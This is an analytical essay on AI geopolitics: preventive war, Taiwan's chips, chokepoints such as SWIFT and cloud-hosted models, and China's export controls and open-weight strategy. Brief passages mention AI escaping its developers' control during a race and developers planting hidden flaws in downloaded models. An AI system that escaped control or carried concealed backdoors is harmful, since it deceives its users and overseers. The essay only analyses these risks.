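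Hidden attacks add to the danger because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its command systems, and both sides might then expect to win. Rival governments can also mistake a company's achievements for a state's. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, treated the private laboratory's skills as an extension of American state power.

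Better information would reduce these mistakes, but it would not solve the commitment problem. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied how the two problems interact and argued that large, sudden shifts in power usually result from a state's deliberate investment in arms. If a rival can see the investment clearly, the threat of a preventive attack should deter the state from making it. War becomes likely when the rival cannot tell whether the investment is happening, and it may then attack a programme that does not exist, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. AI fits this description well, because a rival can easily see the buildings that house the computers but not how the computers are used.

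In a crisis, fear of a preventive attack can turn into fear of an immediate one. In Powell's model, bargaining fails if striking first gives too great an advantage. If war would destroy 20% of the prize, bargaining fails when a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it attacks first than if its rival does. A cyberattack that blinded the other side's forces could create that large an advantage. Fearon doubts, however, that the advantage of striking first has often caused wars by itself. Even in July 1914, when generals greatly overrated this advantage, political leaders worried about it only late in the crisis.

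### Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan is where these fears are most likely to add to an existing dispute. Beijing claims the island, and the United States arms it. Taiwan also makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

Taiwan's chip plants resemble what Fearon calls strategic territory, land whose loss would weaken a state in every later dispute. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for tiny islands to help defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it did not trust Stalin to stop there, and the two countries went to war. Washington could reason about Taiwan as Finland did about the islands, because Chinese control of the world's most advanced chip production might weaken the United States in every later dispute with China.

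That reasoning is flawed because China could occupy the plants but not run them for long without American and allied suppliers. Conquest would deny the chips to America without giving China a comparable supply.

Beijing might be tempted to attack Taiwan to cut off the supply of advanced chips if it believed that American AI was about to give Washington a decisive advantage. The United States owns far more of the world's AI computing power than China does and would be hurt more by losing the supply of new chips. China would also lose smuggled Nvidia chips, most of which TSMC would have made. As the United States carries out its plan to move chip production home, an attack would do less damage to American AI, so a Chinese government considering such an attack would have reason to act sooner.

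All of this is inference from the structure of the industry. China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI boom, and a war for the island would do enormous damage unrelated to chips. AI is more likely to affect the timing and stakes of such a war than to be its main cause. Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that AI-assisted targeting could also help China disable American forces early in an attack. However, he expects better targeting to favour defenders in general, because attackers have to cross open ground or water. Mueller notes that once a war over Taiwan began, each side might bomb or hack the other's AI industry, even if AI had not caused the war.

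### Who expects an attack

Patell and Guest place two groups of writers at opposite ends of the debate. At one end are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they argue that a state racing towards superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate the rest. Rivals would therefore have strong reasons to stop the project, first by spying and sabotage and if necessary by striking data centres. They think the threat of such sabotage could deter states from racing, but this depends on how reliably states could detect and stop one another's projects.

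In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumption used to justify an American race to superintelligence also makes the race likely to start a war. The assumption is that superintelligence will bring overwhelming military power, so the United States must build it first. If that is true, they argue, China can see it too, and has as much reason to prevent an American victory as the United States has to seek one. Katzke and Futerman add that competitors would skimp on safety and might lose control of their AI, and that whoever controlled a successful American project could become too powerful for American democracy to restrain.

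The argument is a good reply to anyone who wants to race and expects China not to respond. It is weaker as a prediction, because it holds only if both governments believe superintelligence will be decisive. If Washington raced on that belief while Beijing thought it was hype, the risk of preventive attack would be low, though the other two dangers would remain.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, is among the more sceptical studies. It examines the conditions that raise or lower the pressure to attack, and leaders' beliefs about AI are central. According to the newsletter Import AI, the paper finds that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Rendall and colleagues cite the paper to support the objection that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and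 that it is hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computer research.

The history of attacks on nuclear programmes supports the sceptics. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of those countries had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, when China already had a bomb, and decided against it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the years when only the United States had the bomb. States have struck when they expected to survive retaliation, as the worked example predicts. But the record also shows that governments will use force to stop a technology they fear when they expect the consequences for themselves to be small, and some attacks on AI would be much cheaper and easier to deny than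 an air raid.

Mueller raises a different doubt, that China may not want to stop American AI at all. It could let American companies pay for the breakthroughs, copy or steal the results, and try to put them to use faster. An attack would then destroy the research that China hoped to exploit. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AI built by a private company. Copying makes sense only while China expects to catch up, so it would become less attractive if the American lead began to grow quickly. The United States might then have its own motive to attack. Mueller notes that the first state to reach AGI might strike its rivals to keep its advantage.

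In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that being first to AGI would probably not let a state conquer or easily coerce a rival that still had nuclear weapons, so he sees no case for panic or for attacking first. In the worked example, this would mean that AI does not reduce d′ by much. His argument depends on AI being unable to defeat a nuclear deterrent, which other writers dispute. Even if he is right, governments that wrongly expect AI to be decisive could still attack.

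A state could also be tempted to go to war because keeping the peace is too expensive. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Eisenhower did not attack, and AI is less likely to create this pressure than missiles were, because data centres, though very expensive, also earn money from customers.

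### When officials start to believe

Rendall and colleagues think that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence or experience of it. That makes preventive war less likely for now, although the same complacency could lead governments to ignore the risk of losing control of AI. Officials might also conclude that sabotage would not work. But states have accepted a risk of nuclear war before, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

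Disbelief therefore offers only temporary protection, and it could make the eventual danger worse. Officials who change their minds about AI in a month will see one enormous shift in power, the kind that the models associate with war, and will have little time to check whether they are right. If they had followed AI closely for years, they would have seen many small shifts and had time to bargain over them.

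Some American officials already talk as though the AI race will be decisive. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese officials can read these statements as evidence of what the United States wants a lead for, though the statements do not show that Washington would go to war over AI. Rendall and colleagues find that China, at least in public, does not clearly speak or act as if it were racing to superintelligence. They warn that this might change if China came to believe the American account of the race.

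## The case that control of shared networks turns partners into dependants

Preventive attack is mainly a danger between rivals, but most states that rely on American AI are friendly to the United States and trade with it willingly. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how willing trade can give one side power over the other. Both sides gain from trade, so both lose if it stops, but they rarely lose equally. The side that would lose less can threaten to stop trading, and the other will make concessions to keep the trade going.

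Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Ending the trade would have been disastrous for many Bulgarian farmers but only a nuisance for Germany. Hirschman also noticed that exporters who depend on one foreign buyer press their own government to keep that buyer happy, so the stronger state may never need to make a threat.

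The economic historian Barry Eichengreen recalls that the book received little attention, but economists have lately returned to it. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, find that governments adjust their trade to gain this kind of power when relations worsen and they expect disputes. Dependence can therefore result from an expected dispute as well as cause one, so it is hard to tell from history how much trouble dependence creates by itself.

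### How a hub gives power

Hirschman's Bulgaria could at least look for other customers, but in the networks Farrell and Newman (2019) studied in *Weaponised interdependence*, a country under pressure may have to go through the same intermediary to reach any partner at all. Connecting 1,000 banks directly to one another would take 499,500 links, but connecting each to a central exchange takes 1,000. The exchange also becomes more useful with every bank that joins, so newcomers choose it over smaller competitors. Without anyone planning it, companies looking for efficiency end up sending most of their business through a few hubs, and a user who wants to leave has to persuade many others to leave too.

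A state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard at the centre could observe every inmate. The state can also bar someone from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Their theory requires a network with few hubs and no easy way round them, so a big market is not enough. Oil does not qualify, because it has many sellers and no single point of control. The state must have physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and if several states share jurisdiction, they have to cooperate. It also needs laws and agencies that can give orders to whoever runs the hub. Drezner's (2020) definition in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* covers only "a contained system", and if members can easily leave, the state that controls the hub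 has little bargaining power.

American power over the internet shows why domestic institutions matter. Under the PRISM programme, the government could compel technology companies to hand over foreigners' data. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, said, "This is a home game for us." But when Farrell and Newman were writing, the government had few legal tools for ordering these companies to cut other countries off, and successive administrations thought that an open internet served American interests.

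### Britain's telegraph cables

Before the First World War, urgent messages between continents travelled by submarine telegraph cable. The historian Jorma Ahvenainen puts the British share of these cables at about 80%. Stuttaford, in *Agencies of disruption*, puts it at more than half in 1913, after some competition to lay cables. Even on the lower figure, Britain was the hub of the network. The Museum of the History of Science, Oxford, notes that an enemy would have had to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, but only 15 to isolate Canada and five to isolate South Africa.

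Britain had prepared to use this position. According to Cox (2016), in *Zimmerman Telegram*, British planners first worked out how to cut Germany's cables in 1911, aiming to force German messages onto wireless or other routes that Britain could intercept. On 5 August 1914, about three hours after Britain entered the war, the cable ship *Alert* left Dover. Within hours it had cut almost all of Germany's communications with the outside world, as the BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One* describes. Censors had meanwhile taken up posts at cable stations from Cornwall to Hong Kong. In Britain alone, 180 censors handled 50,000 messages a day. Across the whole system, censors checked 80 million messages during the war.

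Britain spied on the communications of neutral countries as well as its enemy's, including those of the United States, which it wanted as an ally. The United States let Germany send diplomatic messages over American diplomatic lines, which passed through London, where British codebreakers read them. In January 1917 Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used this route for a telegram that proposed an alliance with Mexico and offered it American territory. Britain wanted to show Washington the telegram without revealing how it had been intercepted. *The Zimmermann Telegram and Room 40* (2017) explains that Britain therefore handed over another copy, which the German embassy in Washington had forwarded to Mexico, so that the message would seem to have leaked there. The telegram helped bring the United States into the war that April.

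*How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* (2016) argues that Germans invested in wireless telegraphy because they believed the British were misusing cables, including to spy and to turn neutral countries against Germany. A German-Dutch company also laid its own Pacific cables, which made the island of Yap an important hub, according to the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford.

These alternatives only partly worked. Tworek (2014) recounts in *Wireless Telegraphy* that Britain and its allies soon captured or destroyed many of the wireless towers Germany had put up in Africa, China and the Pacific. The station at Nauen, near Berlin, could reach North America and kept transmitting. In October 1916 its news service reached about 2,000 American newspapers, though Tworek finds that it did little to change opinion in neutral countries. Because nobody could cut a radio signal, wireless partly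 freed Germany from the chokepoint. But it also made Germany easier to watch, since anyone with a receiver could listen and the British had a copy of the German navy's codebook.

### SWIFT and Iran

When a bank sends money abroad, it has to tell another bank whom to pay and how much. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries these instructions but does not hold or move the money. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly to avoid depending on a system owned by the bank now known as Citibank. In doing so, they created a hub that governments could exploit. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried 6.5 billion messages a year.

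Farrell and Newman trace how governments gained access to SWIFT's records. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for them, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records. SWIFT kept a copy in Virginia, which made the demand especially hard to refuse. The Treasury searched the data for terrorists' money in secret until the *New York Times* exposed the programme in 2006. Some Europeans protested, but the dominant parties in EU politics quietly accepted the programme as long as Washington shared what it found.

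Cutting Iran off from SWIFT took pressure from both the United States and the EU. In January 2012 an American campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran, complained to SWIFT that Iran was using it to finance a nuclear weapons programme. In February a Senate committee backed a bill that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself. In March the EU prohibited SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them, including the central bank. Reconnecting them became one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear talks, and the July 2015 agreement granted this in return for strict limits on Iran's nuclear programme.

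The sequence fits the theory well, but the SWIFT ban was not the only pressure on Iran. The EU also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Nobody can say how much of Iran's willingness to negotiate came from losing access to SWIFT.

In 2018 President Trump pulled out of the Iran nuclear agreement, which the EU tried to keep alive. SWIFT nonetheless disconnected important Iranian banks again, saying that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman think that Washington might have struggled to act in 2012 if Europe had opposed it. By 2018, the threat of American sanctions was enough despite European opposition. France, Germany and Britain then set up a payment channel, INSTEX, so that companies could trade with Iran without using American-controlled finance. But European companies had far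 more to lose in the American market than they could gain in Iran, and INSTEX completed only one transaction, for medical goods, before it closed in 2023.

Yet Washington did not get what it wanted from Iran either. From 2019 Iran broke the agreement's limits on uranium enrichment one after another. It had already made concessions to regain access to SWIFT and lost it again within three years, so it had little reason to expect a second bargain to last. This is another form of the commitment problem, because a state that can close a chokepoint at will is going to struggle to get much in exchange for a promise to keep it open.

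### Cloud services and AI models

Cloud computing fits Farrell and Newman's conditions well. Three American companies hold most of the world market, and American law applies to them even abroad. Customers build their software around one company's systems, so switching providers is slow and expensive. Just Security reports that Canada has committed $2 billion to AI infrastructure under its own control, but that American cloud companies still operate key facilities. It adds that American institutions produced 40 notable AI models in 2025, compared with three from Europe.

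Washington also has legal tools for AI that it lacked for the internet. Its June 2026 order to Anthropic blocked access to a finished service, much as earlier export controls had blocked access to chips.

A hosted model runs in its owner's data centre. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers but never get a copy of the model, so the owner, or a government that can give the owner orders, can stop the service at once. A chip keeps working after a dispute with its maker, at least until it breaks down or needs software that the maker will no longer supply. A worried government can buy extra chips in advance, but it can't stockpile a hosted model's future answers. It can download an open-weight model and keep using it, provided it also has chips to run it on.

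Hosting combines the panopticon and chokepoint effects in one company. To get help with a contract or a military supply plan, the customer has to send the details to the supplier's computers. Encryption in transit does not hide them from the supplier, because the model needs unencrypted text to answer. Contracts can forbid the supplier to keep or study the data, but they offer little protection against a court order from the supplier's own government. A supplier could also make the service slower, more expensive or slightly worse for one customer, who might take a long time to notice.

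A gradual loss of computing can be greater than a sudden one. Suppose that AI chips last five years and that a country has bought them at a steady rate. Under a ban on new chips, it would lose a fifth of its computing capacity after one year and two-fifths after two. If a foreign supplier instead switched off the hosted models that the country used, it would lose the whole service that day but might have a substitute running in six weeks. The total loss over those six weeks would be about the same as over the first 13 months of the chip ban. After five years of the ban, the country would have lost the equivalent of two and a half years' worth of computing.

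In Keohane and Nye's terms, users of hosted models are highly sensitive but perhaps not very vulnerable. Their vulnerability depends largely on where the substitute comes from. A ministry that switches from one American model to another still relies on a supplier subject to the US government. A Chinese open-weight model would free it from Washington's orders, but would perform somewhat worse and raise doubts about what its developers put into it.

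A supplier's ability to cut off service quickly could make a crisis worse. A government that ran its military logistics on a foreign cloud would have to move them before a war with the supplier's country or one of its allies began. The supplier's government could see the move and take it as a sign that war was coming.

In *The Enshittification of American Power*, an essay published by WIRED in July 2025, Farrell and Newman compare American power to an online platform. "Enshittification" is the writer Cory Doctorow's word for the way platforms treat users well until they cannot easily leave, and then exploit them. Farrell and Newman argue that Washington has begun to treat its allies this way, because they rely on the dollar, American weapons and American satellite internet. In another essay that year, *The Brewing Transatlantic Tech War*, which RealClearWorld excerpted, they warned Alphabet,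 Meta and OpenAI that they could lose access to the European market because of their closeness to President Trump. On this view, an AI company can lose foreign customers without cutting anyone off, if it looks like part of a government that might.

### Digital colonialism

Many writers on the Global South think dependence does harm even if nobody is ever cut off. Michael Kwet's *Digital Colonialism* (2019) argues that American companies exercise imperial control over poorer countries because they own the software, hardware and network connections that everyone there has to use. Kwet compares this infrastructure to the railways that colonial powers built to carry raw materials to the coast. The companies collect rent and data, and Western intelligence agencies gain a means of surveillance. His main case is South Africa, where Uber takes a share of each fare and Google and Facebook take advertising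 money that used to support local newspapers.

In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias apply the term "data colonialism" to Chinese companies as well as American ones. Historical colonialism took land and labour, and in their account the new kind appropriates human life by turning everyday behaviour into data that companies treat as free to take. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that imported AI often fits African societies badly, crowds out local products and leaves the continent dependent on Western software.

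AI has given these writers new evidence. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that an OpenAI contractor had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could train a filter. The workers helped make a product whose profits went mostly to the United States.

Critics object that colonial rule rested on conquest and mass killing, and that nobody forces a Kenyan shopkeeper to use WhatsApp. Couldry and Mejias reply that their comparison is with colonialism's extraction of resources, not its violence. This reply leaves out what users get in return. A free messaging service may be worth more to the shopkeeper than the data it collects, and most people who make these arguments measure neither. States can also refuse. In 2016 India's telecoms regulator banned Facebook's Free Basics, which gave people free access to a small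 selection of websites on terms that Facebook set. India could do this because Facebook badly wanted its market, and a country of five million people would have had less bargaining power.

The colonial argument fills a gap in Farrell and Newman's theory, which is mostly about governments giving orders. If Kwet is right, a country can lose income and skills for decades through ordinary business, with no order from Washington or Beijing. This gradual loss is less likely to start a war than a sudden cut-off, but it would leave the country with less money and expertise to build an alternative if it needed one.

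### Driving customers away

Farrell and Newman expect weaponised interdependence to become less effective the more it is used, because each time a state exploits a hub, others have more reason to avoid it. After Western politicians talked of cutting Russia off from SWIFT in 2014, President Putin said that America was "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Russia began work on its own messaging system that year, and China launched one for payments in its currency in 2015. When the United States barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American parts in 2018, China's government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips.

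Claims that this decline is under way have often been wrong. SWIFT's traffic rose from 6.5 billion messages in 2016 to more than 10 billion in 2021, despite the second expulsion of Iranian banks. Rivals have the strongest motive to leave, but most of the world's business does not go through them. Farrell and Newman agree with Drezner that the real threat to American control would come if allies left, since European states have hubs of their own or could credibly build them. The failure of INSTEX suggests that allies will tolerate a lot before leaving, though they may be less patient now. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that great powers had begun to use economic integration as a weapon.

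AI customers could leave faster than banks left SWIFT. A bank gains nothing from a rival messaging system until other banks join it, whereas a company can change its AI model on its own. Cloud services are harder to replace, and chips are harder still. If Washington misused its position, it would probably lose customers for models first, while keeping its hold on the layers where they have no alternative.

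### How interdependence restrains the strong

Keohane and Nye doubted that any one country could dominate global networks for long, because they thought a network has several possible hubs and competitors fill the gaps over time. Nye later added that states whose economies and computer systems are entangled will hesitate to attack one another's systems, because they would damage their own. Farrell and Newman answered that finance and the internet became more centralised as they grew.

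Britain's experience in 1914 gives Nye some support. Nicholas Lambert's *Planning Armageddon* (2012) describes a British plan to wreck the German economy by denying it the shipping, banking, insurance and communications that Britain dominated. In Lambert's account, the government abandoned the boldest parts soon after the war began because they were hurting British business and angering the United States. Other historians doubt that the government ever fully adopted them.

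Germany's own cables had no such protection, because few other countries relied on them and Britain lost almost nothing by cutting them. *Weaponized Interdependence or Shared Resilience* (2026) similarly warns that separate "trusted" networks of undersea internet cables would leave fewer alternative routes and create more reason to disrupt them. A state that builds its own AI infrastructure faces the same trade-off. It becomes harder to cut off by legal order, but a rival that no longer shares the system has less to lose by sabotaging it.

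Interdependence restrains some uses of a hub more than others. American cloud companies earn so much in Europe that cutting off the whole continent would hurt them badly, but dropping one small country would barely affect them, just as Germany could have done without Bulgaria. Spying does the hub state no harm until someone exposes it. A partner is safest if it controls something the stronger side needs just as urgently, as China does with rare earths, but few of America's customers have anything comparable.

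## China's case against American technological hegemony

China can answer American pressure by restricting its rare earth exports, but its government officially opposes any country holding such a chokepoint over others. Chinese officials argue that the United States endangers peace by seeking military superiority through AI, that American-led groups keep other countries from developing, and that the United Nations should write the rules.

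### Absolute military advantage

In December 2021 China asked all countries, especially major ones, to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" through AI. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), seeking such an advantage makes miscalculation more likely, weakens trust and upsets the strategic balance. The ministry has since repeated the request and warned of an arms race.

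The ministry does not explain how this would happen, but nuclear weapons are the clearest case. China has far fewer warheads than the United States and relies on some of its missiles surviving an attack. If AI helped American forces find those missiles, China would have to build more or prepare to launch them sooner, and either response would make Americans less safe too. The argument is also consistent with Powell's finding that bargaining fails when power shifts too far in a single step.

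However, the request is too vague to bind any government, because the ministry never defines "absolute" advantage and lets countries go on improving their "legitimate defense capabilities". A country that is behind also has the most to gain from asking the leader to slow down. Some Chinese officers openly hope to get ahead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of China's Central Military Commission, who called the military use of AI a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. Overtaking a rival is a smaller ambition than absolute advantage, but neither American nor Chinese planners can easily tell where the other side's ambitions would stop.

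### Exclusive groups and the United Nations

President Xi Jinping announced China's general position on AI in October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the foreign ministry says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, and calls for countries to share AI on open-source terms.

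Beijing also complains that Washington "overstretches" the concept of national security. The same chip can run a weather forecast or help design a weapon, so a government that wants to restrict ordinary trade can nearly always find a military reason. Xi repeated this complaint at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and warned against "new historical injustice" towards poorer countries, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026). The Jakarta Post (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country".

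The AI Action Plan openly states the American ambition that Beijing objects to. Poorer countries also have some reason to worry, because in January 2025 Washington capped the number of advanced chips that most of the world could buy. But it dropped the rule in May, and most of the present controls are aimed at China. When Xi speaks for the developing world, he is also asking for something that China wants.

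The United Nations suits this position because developing countries have most of the votes in the General Assembly and China has a veto in the Security Council. In the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), China calls the UN the "main channel" for helping poorer countries catch up and for building a fair system of digital governance. The plan also calls for an open flow of "non-sensitive" technology, which leaves each government to decide what is sensitive. Beijing objects when Washington uses that same freedom. China has also set up an AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai, which a consultant described to Fortune (2026) as an answer to Pax Silica.

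Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes over five years, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 of them. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of responses to his speech, Johanna Costigan thinks these offers matter more to countries without leading AI companies than sceptics in Washington assume. But she doubts that China would put its promises of equality above its political preferences. Taiwan is developing a language model to rely less on Chinese data and models, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that in the name of cultural diversity.

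Chinese officials apply the same argument to American warnings about AI. In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman replied that "fear-mongering" and vicious competition would only hamper governance.

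### Disagreement among Chinese scholars

Some Chinese scholars have cautioned their own government against overstretching security. In 2022 Jia Qingguo, a professor at Peking University and a government adviser, warned that a country pursuing absolute security would face uncontrollable costs and become less secure. He pointed to the Soviet Union, which ruined itself with military spending.

Chinese scholars disagree about how much China can safely do alone. In January 2022 an institute at Peking University concluded that both countries would lose from separating their technology industries and that China would probably lose more. The institute soon removed the report from its website, so published opinion in China probably understates the disagreement. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University, a well-known realist, is less troubled by rivalry itself. In *Bipolar Rivalry in the Early Digital Age*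 (2020) he treats competition for digital superiority as the central contest between the two powers, which contrasts sharply with Xi's "symphony of international cooperation".

### Making chips at home

In practice, the Chinese government has responded by relying less on American technology. In 2024 it set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, regulators even told China's largest technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia processor designed for the Chinese market. The order guaranteed customers for Chinese chipmakers but left AI developers with less computing power.

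That sacrifice is large because Huawei makes so few chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that favours export controls, calculates that Nvidia's H200, which President Trump later approved for sale to China, has more than six times the processing power of the best chip Nvidia could previously sell there. Chinese companies are trying to narrow the gap by designing models and chips together. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in August 2025 that stored its numbers in a format meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. When DeepSeek released its next major model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day.

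### The rare earth controls of 2025

Rare earths give China a way to retaliate while its chip industry catches up. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on nearly all of America's trading partners, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, go into the high-performance magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains. Exporters have to apply case by case and say who will use the material and for what. The licences therefore let Beijing collect information about foreign industry and block exports, two powers much like those that Farrell and Newman describe.

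The October controls followed a new American rule. On 29 September 2025 Washington extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they owned at least half. China responded ten days later, according to the Chinese scholar Cui in *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. On 9 October its commerce ministry issued seven announcements (Geopolitechs, 2025). They added five more rare earths to the control list, as well as equipment for producing rare earths, battery materials and very hard industrial materials. The ministry also blacklisted 14 foreign organisations, including the chip analysis firm TechInsights.

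Announcement No. 61 went furthest, because it applied to goods made outside China. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain magnets and other materials if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, or if it had used Chinese rare earth technology to make them. A Japanese magnet maker might have needed Beijing's permission to sell to a German factory. The ministry would normally refuse applications involving foreign armed forces and decide case by case when the materials were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. Washington's foreign direct product rule works similarly.

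The rule for foreign-made goods was due to start in December, but Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of October. China suspended the October controls for a year, and Washington did the same with its ownership rule. On 9 November 2026, a day before the Chinese suspension ran out, Beijing extended it by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) notes that the two governments were still negotiating a broader trade deal. Later that month Beijing also extended its suspension of an older ban on selling gallium and other metals to the United States, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports.

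| Chinese control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users and uses |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths, production equipment and foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

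A two-month extension helps manufacturers very little, since replacing Chinese refining and magnets would take about a decade, but it gives Beijing another chance to bargain in January.

### Does China follow its own principles?

These controls, like the earlier ban on selling gallium to the United States, are hard to reconcile with China's stated opposition to monopolies and coercive measures. In October 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction", the use of American law against foreigners abroad, in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities*. In the same few days, the ministry announced its own rule for goods made abroad.

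China has continued the practice since suspending that rule. In February 2026 it barred exporters from supplying dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 20 Japanese organisations, including a shipbuilding arm of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (China's Ministry of Commerce, *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on Export Control Measures Targeting Japan*, 2026). In April it did the same to seven European organisations, including the Belgian arms maker FN Herstal, and also prohibited foreigners from passing Chinese dual-use goods on to them (China's Ministry of Commerce, *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on Adding Seven EU Entities to the Restricted Namelist*, 2026). Yet in August China's justice ministry condemned the EU's methods in an investigation of the Chinese retailer JD.com as improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion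 centre (2026).

Chinese officials reply that their controls serve peace. The Ministry of Commerce's *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on China’s Recent Economic and Trade Policies and Measures* defends the October measures as a lawful response to the military importance of rare earths at a time of frequent wars. The ministry said the controls were not bans and that it would approve applications for civilian use that met the rules. It added that Washington's control list had more than 3,000 entries, compared with about 900 on China's.

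The number of entries is a poor measure, because one item with no other supplier can matter more than hundreds that buyers can get elsewhere. Some carmakers had to stop production after April 2025, which is also hard to reconcile with the promise to civilian users. Retaliation is a better defence of the October measures, because China acted after Washington did and the two governments suspended their measures together. It is a weaker defence of the April licensing rules, because they applied to every country, including many that had taken no action against China. China's use of rare earths as leverage also predates the AI dispute. In 2010 Japanese importers reported that shipments had stopped after Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands. Beijing denied imposing an embargo, and scholars still disagree about what happened.

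China's behaviour is further evidence that states with technological chokepoints use them, which supports Beijing's argument that control over other countries' technology is dangerous. But it undermines the claim that the danger comes from America in particular.

### Open-weight models as foreign policy

China has a stronger claim to be different when it comes to AI models. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops*, a working paper for the US congressional commission on China, that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and charge much less than foreign competitors for their best products. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Luong describes a loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which attract more users. Chinese diplomats can cite this as proof that they are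 sincere about sharing. Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, found that Beijing used the terms "open source" and "inclusive AI" at the Shanghai conference to argue for its vision of global governance.

The companies have commercial motives too. Sharma describes Qwen as a way to bring customers to Alibaba's cloud. Moonshot AI, which released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, and its revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled. American companies have done similar things. For example, Meta's licence for its Llama models has a restrictive commercial clause.

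A government that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers gets real independence, because Beijing can neither monitor its use of that copy nor cut off its access. The developer may still have trained biases or hidden flaws into the model, and a user's tests may not find them.

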